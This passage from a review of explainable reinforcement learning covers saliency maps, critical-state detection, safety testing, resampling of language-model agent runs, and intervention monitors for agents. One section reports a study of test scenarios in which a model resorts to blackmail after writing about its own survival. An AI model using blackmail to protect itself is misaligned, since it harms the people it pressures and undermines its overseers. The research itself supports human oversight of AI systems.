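They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it without other evidence. The results count more against the explanations than against the maps. In Amidar, changing the score affected how well the agent played, so the map correctly highlighted an input that the agent probably shouldn't have been using, although it didn't show which changes would do the most harm. The Breakout test is also less decisive than it looks, because it measured the saliency of the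 tunnel and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels only in the places where it usually makes them.

### A plausible map in Pong

A saliency map can highlight the right object and still mislead people. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the correlation between the height of its paddle and the height of the ball is above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents played no better than random.

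The unfamiliar picture might have caused part of that collapse. But *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents had evidently learned to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was.

Dillies and colleagues call this shortcut undetectable, which seems too strong, since the map did highlight the opponent's paddle. But a good player might look at the opponent too, so the highlight alone didn't reveal the shortcut. The suspicion came from a second kind of agent rather than from the maps. Delfosse and colleagues had designed this agent to be readable, with a decision tree that used named objects and the distances between them. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the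 ball. After being retrained without the opponent in its inputs, the agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

### Attention over the course of training

Most of the maps above were made from a few frames and a fully trained agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead add up the saliency within each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over 50 frames. They define the agent's *attention* to an object as that object's share of the total. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in attention must come from the network, not the objects' size or colour.

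In Breakout, agents trained with four different algorithms all began by shifting their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, and did so before their results noticeably improved. Later, the agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, turned back to the bricks, which eventually received about 60% of their attention. Agents trained with the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO gave the bricks about 20%.

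Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the surrounding wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN had earned about as much as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so an auditor comparing rewards would have missed the weakness. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

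In a custom version of Pong, the researchers added a second ball that earned no reward. Agents still gave it some attention, and in a separate test where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

The evidence from a third environment is weaker. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agents relied mostly on their sense of the arm's position, probably because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to what the buttons looked like. However, these were separate agents, and they scored far lower (−4.5 on average, compared with 76.4). Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would have tested more directly whether those agents had learned to ignore the buttons.

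The Breakout result supports a common reply to Atrey and colleagues, that maps are still valuable for suggesting hypotheses if experiments then test them. The Amidar score supports it too, since few people would have thought of changing the score without seeing a map. But a blank area on a map is a poor reason to skip a test, as the agent with the backup signal shows. Beylier and colleagues' method also requires someone to label the objects first, and it may overlook relationships such as the distance between the two paddles in Pong.

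### Measuring the effect on the whole run

Ordinary saliency measures the immediate change in the policy's output, but a small change can ruin the task while a large one does no harm. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore measures how inputs affect final success. It studies a robot policy that receives images from two cameras, the position of the robot's arm and a written instruction. It divides each task into three to six phases, at points where the robot's movements change, and treats each input in each phase as a separate block.

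To test a block, they replace its input with an uninformative substitute, such as an average image, throughout the phase. The simulated robot then continues from the resulting state. They restore the blocks one by one in 128 random orders and credit each block with the average change in success when it is restored, known as its *Shapley value*. A block's contribution can depend on which other inputs are available, so varying the order lets the method detect some of the backups that single-feature tests miss.

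In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. Kim and Park then removed the highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. Their method scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on the immediate change in action and 0.278 for a random ranking. Removing each block once and measuring the loss scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse than their method. Like the fidelity test for StateMask, this test favours methods that learn from the same kind of replacement that the test uses.

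Some inputs acted as backups for each other. In pairs where an earlier and a later block seemed to overlap, the later block's average contribution rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier block was missing.

This approach would reveal the remembered signal in the maze, because hiding the signal at the start would reduce the trained agent's success from 98% to about 50%, even though a map of C would be blank. However, it takes much more computation. A task with five phases and four inputs has 20 blocks, and 128 orders require 2,688 runs. Kim and Park tested only one policy in one set of simulated tasks and based the phases of each task on a single successful run.

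### Choosing which states to map

A long run can produce thousands of maps, so an auditor has to choose which ones to look at. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select varied moments from Pac-Man games that were important as measured by the value gap, then laid saliency maps over the video clips. The 133 participants in their study saw either these clips or randomly chosen ones, with or without maps.

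The choice of moments mattered more than the maps. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy, while adding maps made no significant difference. The maps seemed to help people describe the strategies in words, but only with well-chosen clips. Many participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers, and some found them confusing in a video.

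*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition rather than saliency maps. Reward decomposition divides an action's value into the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. Participants needed time to read these breakdowns, so the researchers showed the breakdowns with still images instead of video. This avoided the difficulty of following a saliency map as it moves, but participants couldn't see what happened before and after each decision.

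Selecting states by value gap also limits what an auditor can learn from the maps. The auditor would map C but not A, although a map of A with a lamp over the left door could also show that an agent follows lamps.

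## Large state spaces and language-model agents

The example maze has only three decisions, so every method in the earlier sections is easy to apply there. In larger problems, the methods become hard to apply for different reasons, and some stop working.

| Method | What it needs | What becomes difficult in a large problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | A trained Q function | Trusting the values of actions the agent seldom takes |
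| Policy entropy | The policy's action probabilities | Very little, though actions made of text require sampling |
| Fault-localisation ranking | Many whole runs and a way to group similar states | Visiting each group often enough |
| StateMask | A simulator and a second network | Training the second network |
| Resampling | A simulator that can return to a saved step | Running many continuations from every step |
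| Importance-driven testing | An explicit model of the environment | Repeating a calculation over every state |

The value gap is quick to compute with a Q network, which can score every action in a state in one pass. But many language-model agents, including those trained with GRPO, have no Q function, so the gap can't be computed this way for them.

Fault localisation can score a state only if the agent keeps returning to it, so Pouget and colleagues had to shrink their Atari screens. StateMask works in games as large as StarCraft II because its network can score states it wasn't trained on, but nothing guarantees that those scores are right.

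### Importance-driven testing

With an explicit model of the environment, a tester can prove where a policy is safe without checking most of its decisions, as Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) show in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. The model must list every state, the actions available in each and the probability of each outcome. The tester also supplies a safety rule, such as never touching lava, and the lowest acceptable probability of obeying it.

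For every state, the algorithm calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The *optimistic estimate* assumes that the agent always takes the safest action, and the *pessimistic estimate* assumes that it always takes the most dangerous one. The agent's true probability must lie between them. The algorithm then ranks the states by

rank(s) = max e(s, a) − min e(s, a)

where e(s, a) is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. This is the best-minus-worst value gap, with safety in place of return. Amir and Amir's objection to that gap, that it gives too much weight to actions no sensible agent would take, has less force here. The tester doesn't yet know what the agent will do, and one fatal action among many is worth ruling out.

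Next, the algorithm queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, deletes from the model the actions the policy would not take there, and recalculates both estimates. Each query can only bring the estimates closer together. A state is provably safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches the acceptable probability, and unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls below that level. The process repeats until the two estimates nearly agree everywhere or the testing budget runs out.

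Suppose the rule in the maze is never to fall off the ledge, and the agent always takes its most likely action. The model needs two copies each of A, B and C, one for each colour of the signal, because the agent might act differently after green and purple. At C the agent has already passed the ledge, so the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are both 1. At A and B the optimistic estimate is 1 and the pessimistic estimate is 0. Only the two copies of B have a rank above 0, and querying the policy at those two states is enough to determine whether the agent keeps the rule from each of the six.

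The ranking must be updated after each answer. If one of the doors at A led around the ledge, A would start with a rank of 0, because an agent that went through the other door might still cross safely. If an answer then showed that the policy steps off the ledge, the rank of A would rise to 1, and the algorithm would query the choice of door next. The method starts by assuming perfect play and replaces that assumption with the agent's actual behaviour one answer at a time, so it avoids having to choose between Q* and Q.

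The first experiment used a 7 by 7 grid in which slippery tiles surrounded a patch of lava. The agent could face four directions, which made 196 states. One agent was trained from a single starting state. With 33 queries to its policy, the method proved that it was safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51, which include any states where no policy could guarantee safety. Querying states in random order took nearly all 196 queries to reach the same result. A second agent, trained from random starting states, was safe from every state where safety was possible.

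In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to fly past buildings in gusty wind, with at least a 95% chance of avoiding a collision and staying within bounds. The model had 25,517 states. Pranger and colleagues tested five policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, one for each level of wind noise. Three were safe from every state where that was possible. The other two acted unsafely in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was available. Ranking the states cut the running time from 1,793 seconds to 269 at the lowest noise level, but only from 4,016 to 2,422 at the highest.

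The Atari game Skiing had about 2.2 million states, each giving the skier's position, tilt and speed. To save time, the researchers grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and tested 20% of the states in each. The algorithm marked a whole cluster safe if all the tested states were safe, and unsafe if any of them failed.

With clusters averaging 25 states, testing a fifth of the states cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, about as much as expected. Running time fell only from 127 to 86 minutes, because calculating the estimates for the whole model still took about 40 minutes. Larger clusters saved less, since each failure counted against more states and led to more testing around them.

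Clustering also gives up the guarantee. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, a test of five random states will miss it 80% of the time. Even if five are unsafe, the test will miss all of them 29% of the time. The method works well only if the agent behaves similarly throughout each cluster, which is one of the things testing is meant to establish.

With or without clustering, the method needs a model, and its conclusions depend on that model's accuracy. The number of queries may stay small, but the calculation covers every state, and each extra on-off feature of the environment doubles the number of states, so twenty would multiply it by about a million. The method also assumes a deterministic policy, and it can detect a failure only if the rule covers it. For example, an agent that follows lamps to the wrong exit would pass the ledge test.

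### When a state never recurs

For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, including the task, the model's output and its tools' responses. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible histories of 100 tokens. Two attempts at the same task almost never produce the same history, so a method that counts visits to each state would record only one visit to most states.

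Researchers can instead group similar steps. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs of each task, used a text encoder to turn each action and the response to it into a list of numbers, and grouped steps with similar numbers. In a set of customer-service tasks, a simple classifier given only the groups a run had visited could often predict whether the run succeeded. It ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the model behind the agent. In a set of medical tasks, the range was 69% to 79%.

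These groups are useful for predicting success, but a group associated with failure may contain steps that come after the decisive mistake. Grouping can also create aliased states because it ignores what happened earlier in the run.

### Resampling and its cost

*Resampling* avoids the need for groups by returning to the same history on purpose. The researcher restores a recorded run to a chosen step, lets the model continue many times, and counts how often it succeeds. Doing this just before and just after a step shows how much the step changed the chance of success:

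effect of the step = success rate after it − success rate before it

If the environment responds predictably, the rate before the step estimates V(s) and the rate after it estimates Q(s, a). The effect is therefore the advantage of the action the model took.

In a maze run where the trained agent falls off the ledge, the success rate drops from 0.98 to 0 at B. In a successful run, it rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. Resampling is therefore useful for explaining a failure that has already happened, but much less useful for finding a danger the agent nearly always avoids.

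The estimates are noisy. If the success rate is near p and the researcher draws N continuations at each point, the 95% margin of error for an effect is about

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/N)

To estimate how much computation resampling takes, we can use the software-repair agents in Zhang's survey, which averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A continuation from a random turn is about half as long as a full run. The table shows the estimates for resampling at every turn, with p set to 0.5, where the margin of error is largest.

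| Continuations per turn | Margin of error | Equivalent number of full runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.44 | 320 | 42 million |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 3,200 | 420 million |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | 32,000 | 4.2 billion |

Picking the largest of many noisy effects makes the problem worse. If none of 64 turns makes a difference and each is tested with 100 continuations, the largest apparent drop in the success rate would typically be around 0.17. A researcher should therefore retest the turns with the largest apparent drops, using fresh samples.

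A binary search takes less computation than testing every turn. If the success rate is 0.9 at the start of a run and 0 at the end, the researcher can test the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the larger drop, and so on. Six rounds will narrow 64 turns down to one, with roughly a tenth of the computation or less. The search may miss a second critical step, and it can find the wrong step if the success rate rises and falls several times.

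Reasoning in text is the easiest case because the saved text is the complete state. For an agent that edits files or places orders, the researcher also has to restore the files or the state of the shop. That is possible in a test environment but often not in the real world.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled language models' answers token by token and looked for points where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. They found many of these points, which they call forking tokens, across seven tasks, and some were as minor as a punctuation mark. Their test is whether the choice of token changes the result, while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* uses the same name for tokens with high entropy.

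Resampling whole sentences takes less compute and gives results that are easier to interpret. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues had a model replace one sentence of its reasoning and continue from there, about 100 times for each sentence. They measured how much the final answers changed, keeping only replacements with a different meaning, because an important sentence could look irrelevant if the model merely reworded it. The sentences with the largest effects mostly set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work, while routine calculations tended to matter less.

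Even replacing a sentence with one that has a different meaning may not permanently remove an idea, since the model can generate it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling whenever the idea reappeared. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

They also studied test scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail, sometimes after writing about its own survival. Resampling the sentences about survival had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, so it would probably be wrong to read them as the model's motive. Inserting sentences written by someone else had smaller and less stable effects than choosing among sentences the model had produced, so edited text seems a poor substitute for resampling.

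### Runs that stay undecided until the end

Resampling takes the least computation at the final step, because nothing runs after it. Gill and colleagues resampled the final step in simulated medical consultations, where a model questions a patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. They kept each consultation fixed up to the diagnosis, then generated the diagnosis ten more times. For each of four models, they used ten consultations from each of 20 cases.

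| Model | All ten diagnoses right, or all ten wrong | More than two but fewer than eight right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, a substantial minority of consultations were still undecided after the model had collected all its evidence. Ten draws give only a rough estimate, since a model that is right 90% of the time will get all ten right in about a third of cases. But this imprecision can't explain the difference between GPT-5.6-Terra and the others.

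The final step is critical in these consultations because the same evidence can lead to a right or wrong diagnosis. But an earlier decision may matter just as much. For example, ordering another blood test might have made the diagnosis obvious, and resampling only the diagnosis would not show this.

### Where does help change the result?

Most of the tests above measure which decisions can change the result when the model acts for itself. A supervisor may care more about where outside help would improve the result. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this at every step except the last in 1,864 runs, producing about 82,000 continuations. The agents were built on two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. They used simulated apps, did household tasks in a text game and shopped in an online store.

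At each step, they tried four kinds of help separately:

- the model reflected on its progress towards the goal
- a critic checked the work so far and suggested a correction
- a stronger model chose the next action
- an adviser compared the run with a list of common failures

The agent then continued to the end of the run, and the researchers recorded the change in its score. Help at a random step of a run that would have succeeded anyway lowered the average score in the app tasks by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

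Li and colleagues compared these results with 14 measures of uncertainty, including several based on entropy. In the app tasks, the measures were reasonably good at detecting runs that would fail. A classifier that used all of them ranked a random failed run above a random successful one up to 73% of the time. The measures were much worse at finding the step where help would be most useful.

The most consistent guide to the right step was the model's own probability that its latest step was correct. Even so, for advice based on common failures, the median rank correlation between this probability and the measured benefit of each step was only 0.15. The same measure was among the worst at detecting failed runs with Gemma, so a signal that does poorly on one test can still be the best available for another.

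The true correlation may be higher than 0.15, because each benefit was measured from a single continuation, and chance would weaken the measured correlation even for a perfect signal. Despite the weak correlation, the step this measure ranked first was the best place for help more often than a random step was, with both models and all four kinds of help.

This seems to conflict with the CARL experiments, where entropy was a moderately good guide to critical states. But CARL measured how much the result varied between the model's own actions, not the benefit of outside help. It also pooled states from many tasks, so part of the agreement between entropy and criticality may reflect differences between tasks. Uncertainty appears more useful for identifying runs that are likely to fail than for choosing where in a run to intervene.

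Whether a step is critical may also depend on the kind of help, just as it depends on the default action in action replacement. The four kinds of help produced moderately similar sets of recoverable runs, but their rankings of the steps within a run had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

Combining the signals worked better. Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured benefits, using all 14 measures and the step number, and limited how often it could interrupt successful runs. Across 12 combinations of task, model and timing, it raised scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 over agents without help, and it beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of the 12. Training the monitor required running the agent from every step for each new model, set of tasks and kind of help, so the method moves most of the computation to an earlier stage.

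### Searching for the decisive mistake

Another shortcut is to compare a failed run with successful ones. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the first step where a web-browsing agent clearly departed from the approach in the successful runs. If the agent got stuck in a loop, the language model marked the step where it entered the loop. In one failed run, the agent had to find where the television series *The Chair* was filmed, and the language model marked the third step, where the agent opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name.

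This explanation is plausible and needs no new runs. But agents can often reach the same result by different routes, so the first difference between a failed run and the successful ones may not be the mistake. If a failed run in the maze used the left door at A before falling off the ledge, and the successful runs all used the right door, the first difference would be at A, even if the mistake came later. The analyser looks for a clear contradiction, which may avoid some errors of this kind.

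Wang and colleagues write that the analyser identifies the decisive step with high precision. In their human check, people agreed with the type of failure it assigned in 37 of 40 cases, but this doesn't test whether it found the right step. A better test would resample the run before and after the chosen step.

An agent may need information well before it makes a visible mistake, so even a correctly identified mistake may not be the best place to help. In the app tasks, Li and colleagues found that the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third of a recoverable run, while help was most effective in the middle. Helping at steps judged wrong also improved results less than helping at steps judged correct.

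### Learning to recognise critical steps

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one language model to supervise another as it searched for answers to questions. After each step, the supervisor quickly judges whether to intervene, yes or no. The probability of "yes" is its score for how critical the step is. If the score is high enough, the supervisor reasons at greater length and writes a message to the agent.

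To train the quick judgement, they returned to saved steps, tried several messages at each one, and calculated

priority = average of |mean reward after a message − mean reward without one|

The supervisor learned to put high-priority steps first. Because the formula ignores the sign, a step where messages do harm counts as much as one where they help. Ignoring the sign also means that random variation raises the priority. If success is equally likely with and without a message, and the researcher samples eight continuations of each, the priority will average about 0.2 instead of 0. This average would be lower where success is nearly certain, so the measure tends to favour steps where the outcome is still uncertain.

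Without this training, a supervisor that relied on its instructions raised the average answer score across seven benchmarks by only 1.84 points. Training increased the gain to 6.66 points, with about one message per task. The trained supervisor also helped three agents it hadn't seen in training, with gains of 5.92 to 15.78 points.

In a team of five agents, making the untrained supervisor intervene whenever one agent handed work to another lowered the average score by 7.14 points, whereas the trained version raised it by 5.34. A prompted model's judgement that a step is critical therefore seems a poor guide to action unless someone has tested it.

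The gains alone don't show how much choosing better steps helped, because training also improved the messages. In the main experiment, the supervisor was a newer and more capable model than the agent, so it may also have supplied some of the answers. There is some separate evidence of better timing, since the trained supervisor produced the largest gain per message when Shen and colleagues allowed it few messages, while the untrained one produced little gain per message at any frequency.

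### Values that a model represents but does not use

The signals considered so far come mostly from what a model writes or from its token probabilities. Its internal activations may contain better information. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), Luo, Pan and colleagues trained probes to read the relative value of each available action from the activations of three language models in two environments, a small grid with obstacles and an online shop.

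In the grid, the value of a move depended on the distance left to the goal after it, given the obstacles the agent had seen. In the shop, Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the final rewards. They then compared the probe's top-ranked action with the model's preferred action.

| Environment | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
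|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34% to 58% of states | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Online shop | 40% to 44% | 8% to 13% |

The model's activations contain enough information to identify the better action, but the model often chooses another one, a mismatch called *value-policy dissociation*. In the grid, the probe also did well where the agent had to take a detour, so it wasn't just picking the most direct move toward the goal.

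However, a probe can extract information that does not affect the model's decisions. Luo and colleagues tested for this by changing the activations. Shifting them in the direction that the probe used to read value had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. The effects were more reliable when the shift followed the changes that normally accompany a difference in value, especially in the later layers.

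They then used the probe to choose the better action and the second kind of push to make the model favour it. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the two larger models improved by 6 and 9 percentage points. In the shop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The improvements suggest that the probes' rankings were useful, although the push was also an intervention that was not part of the models' training.

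A probe can find critical states that entropy misses, because it can flag a large value gap where the model is confident and wrong. Once trained, it needs only the activations the model already produces. But training it requires reliable action values from each environment, which may mean running thousands of continuations first, and the method requires access to the model's internals. The three models are also weak by current standards. A stronger model may make better use of the values it represents, much as GPT-5.6-Terra reached the same diagnosis from the same evidence far more reliably than the older models did.

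## Whether critical states help people audit a policy

An auditor who is shown the right states must still draw the right conclusions from them. The auditor may need to predict what a policy will do in a new situation, work out which goal it is pursuing, find its faults, or decide whether to deploy it and when a human should take over. Most user studies measure only one or two of these tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, someone who picks the better of two agents may still not know where that agent will fail.

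### Deciding when to trust a policy

Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people decide when to trust a policy and when to take control from it. In their first study, 72 people looked at six situations from Pong and said which ones required the paddle to make a particular move. They generally agreed on two, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. After learning something about a policy, they said whether they would take control from it in each situation.

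Six groups of participants learned different things about the policy. One group learned only that it won 95% of its games. The other five each saw a set of "critical states" that the researchers had invented, with at most one error per set. One set was correct, one showed the policy making the wrong move, one left out a critical state, and two each included a state that wasn't critical.

People who saw the wrong move trusted the policy much less, were less willing to deploy it and were more likely to think it needed their help. Leaving out a critical state had no such effect. People who saw that set, like those who saw an unnecessary state, took control slightly more often in the two critical situations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

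With about 12 people in each group, the study might have missed a moderate effect. But the omission should have been unusually easy to spot, since the complete set had only two critical states and one was missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is simple, people assumed a policy able to reach one ball could reach the other. An auditor of a more complicated system would have more critical states to check and less idea of which ones should be included.

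People also took control when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who saw the correct set took over in a critical situation, although they had just seen the policy handle a similar one well.

The second study used real policies for steering a simulated car. Policy A had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. Policy B had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that A could handle. Sixty people judged both policies. A third saw ten critical states from each policy, a third watched a one-minute recording of each, and a third saw each policy act in randomly chosen states.

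The researchers chose the critical states by running each policy for 10,000 steps and taking the 10% of states ranked most critical. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the top state from each group.

People who had seen the critical states took control from B significantly more often than from A. The other two groups made no significant distinction between the policies. Those who had seen the critical states also tended to give A higher trust ratings, though that difference was not statistically significant.

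This is good evidence that critical states can help people supervise a trained policy. The two crash rates were close enough that most people would have struggled to tell the policies apart by watching them drive. The result is weaker evidence that people learned where B fails, because the main test combined seven traffic situations and a general distrust of B would have produced the same result. Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy, including the one that failed in simple traffic. That is an improvement only if the takeovers they avoided were unnecessary, and the combined result doesn't show whether they were.

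### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by showing people short clips of two Pac-Man agents, with the score hidden, and asking which agent they would like to play on their behalf. People earned a small bonus for each correct choice. Each pair came from a set of three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average.

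In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people thought this would get it killed.

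The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which also selects for variety. It did better than HIGHLIGHTS for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, and made no significant difference for the other pairs.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly improved accuracy over random clips for only one pair of agents, and people comparing that pair were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary can't tell what it has left out.

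The experiments show that well-chosen clips convey how capable an agent is, but an auditor could usually tell which agent scores higher from the scores themselves. A harder and more useful test would compare agents with similar scores and different weaknesses, as the driving study did.

Huber and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents based on deep neural networks. People made three choices between agents and got an average of 2.1 right with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and 1.63 with random clips. Guessing would give 1.5. When both kinds of clip included saliency maps, the scores were closer and the difference was no longer significant.

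### Identifying the goal

The agents in that study had also learned from different rewards. One earned points only for eating power pills, another lost points whenever a ghost caught it, and a third used the ordinary game score. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more likely to name each agent's goal. This is the most direct evidence here that critical states can help people identify an agent's goal, though these goals were simple and the agents pursued them openly.

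The saliency maps did help people notice that the agents relied mainly on the area immediately around Pac-Man. But the maps were easy to misread. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent must be good if its attention was spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned which parts of the screen to focus on.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

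The largest test of goal identification itself comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals:

- eating dots
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible

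One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and said which goal they thought the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also gives the share of answers in which people said they were confident or very confident, and how often those answers were right.

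| Explanation | What people saw | Accuracy | Confident answers | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Reward summary | The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

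People did better than guessing on all four goals only when they had the video, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. With the reward summary, they did well only on the agent that was trying to lose a life, at 50.5%. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign.

SARFA's score was 2.5 points below chance, a gap that could easily be luck with 400 answers. But for each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. People evidently had consistent ideas about what a highlighted object meant, and those ideas didn't match how the network used it.

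With the videos, people's more confident answers were generally more accurate. With the next-action descriptions, even very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The poor results for next actions are about what we should expect if most of the moments were ambiguous states. An agent whose goal is to survive and one whose goal is to eat dots will both move away from a nearby ghost, so people can learn little from the next move about which agent it is. Five of the 20 moments came from each of the four agents, with no search for situations in which the agents would act differently. The equivalent in the example maze would be showing people an agent turning towards the correct exit while the lamp hangs over that exit.

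None of the four explanations summarised critical states, so the study is only indirect evidence about such summaries. The success of the videos is mildly encouraging, because HIGHLIGHTS also shows a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. But the videos were chosen for their similarity to the current moment, and clips chosen for a large value gap might do better or worse.

The participants also had little time, with a median of 14 minutes for the whole survey, including the instructions. A professional auditor could study each agent for much longer. Some participants said the task or the explanations were confusing. Towers and colleagues add that their agents sometimes played badly, which would have made the goals harder to recognise.

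### Explanations that people prefer

Towers and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they had understood each kind of explanation. The videos scored 3.56 and the next-action descriptions 3.50, although people were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. Ratings like these are therefore not evidence of which explanation works, though they can show which one people like.

This makes it hard to learn much from the user study of StateMask, the method that trains a second network to find the steps where random actions would do the most harm. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a contest between simulated robots, with the critical steps marked by StateMask or by one of three other methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of the participants, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker.

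Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand a policy. Their study didn't test understanding, since nobody had to predict an action, name a goal or find a fault. Matching people's intuition could be a disadvantage in an audit. If a policy treats a strange situation as critical, a good method should report it, and the report will look wrong to anyone who expects the policy to reason as they do.

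### Predicting what the policy will do

Some studies ask people to predict actions, but not always those of the policy itself. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted a decision tree to a trained policy and asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action the tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. Someone could do this perfectly and still be wrong about the policy, because the tree only approximates it. In another game, RoadRunner, one of their trees chose the same action as the original policy in just 54.7% of states.

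Studies with human participants are slow and often small. An expert study of *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents through a graph of causes and effects, covered prediction and trust but had too few participants for statistical comparisons. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises policy summaries, including those based on critical states, for relying only on user studies for evaluation.

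*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the participants with a language model. Its benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. The researchers trained one policy to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a moment in the game and a question, such as why the policy is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

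A language model writes an answer. In a separate step, the same model acts as an evaluator, reading the answer and making five predictions. Each prediction specifies a change to the game and the action the policy should then take. A program makes the changes and runs the policy. The score is the share of predictions that come true, so a persuasive answer gets no credit if the policy behaves differently.

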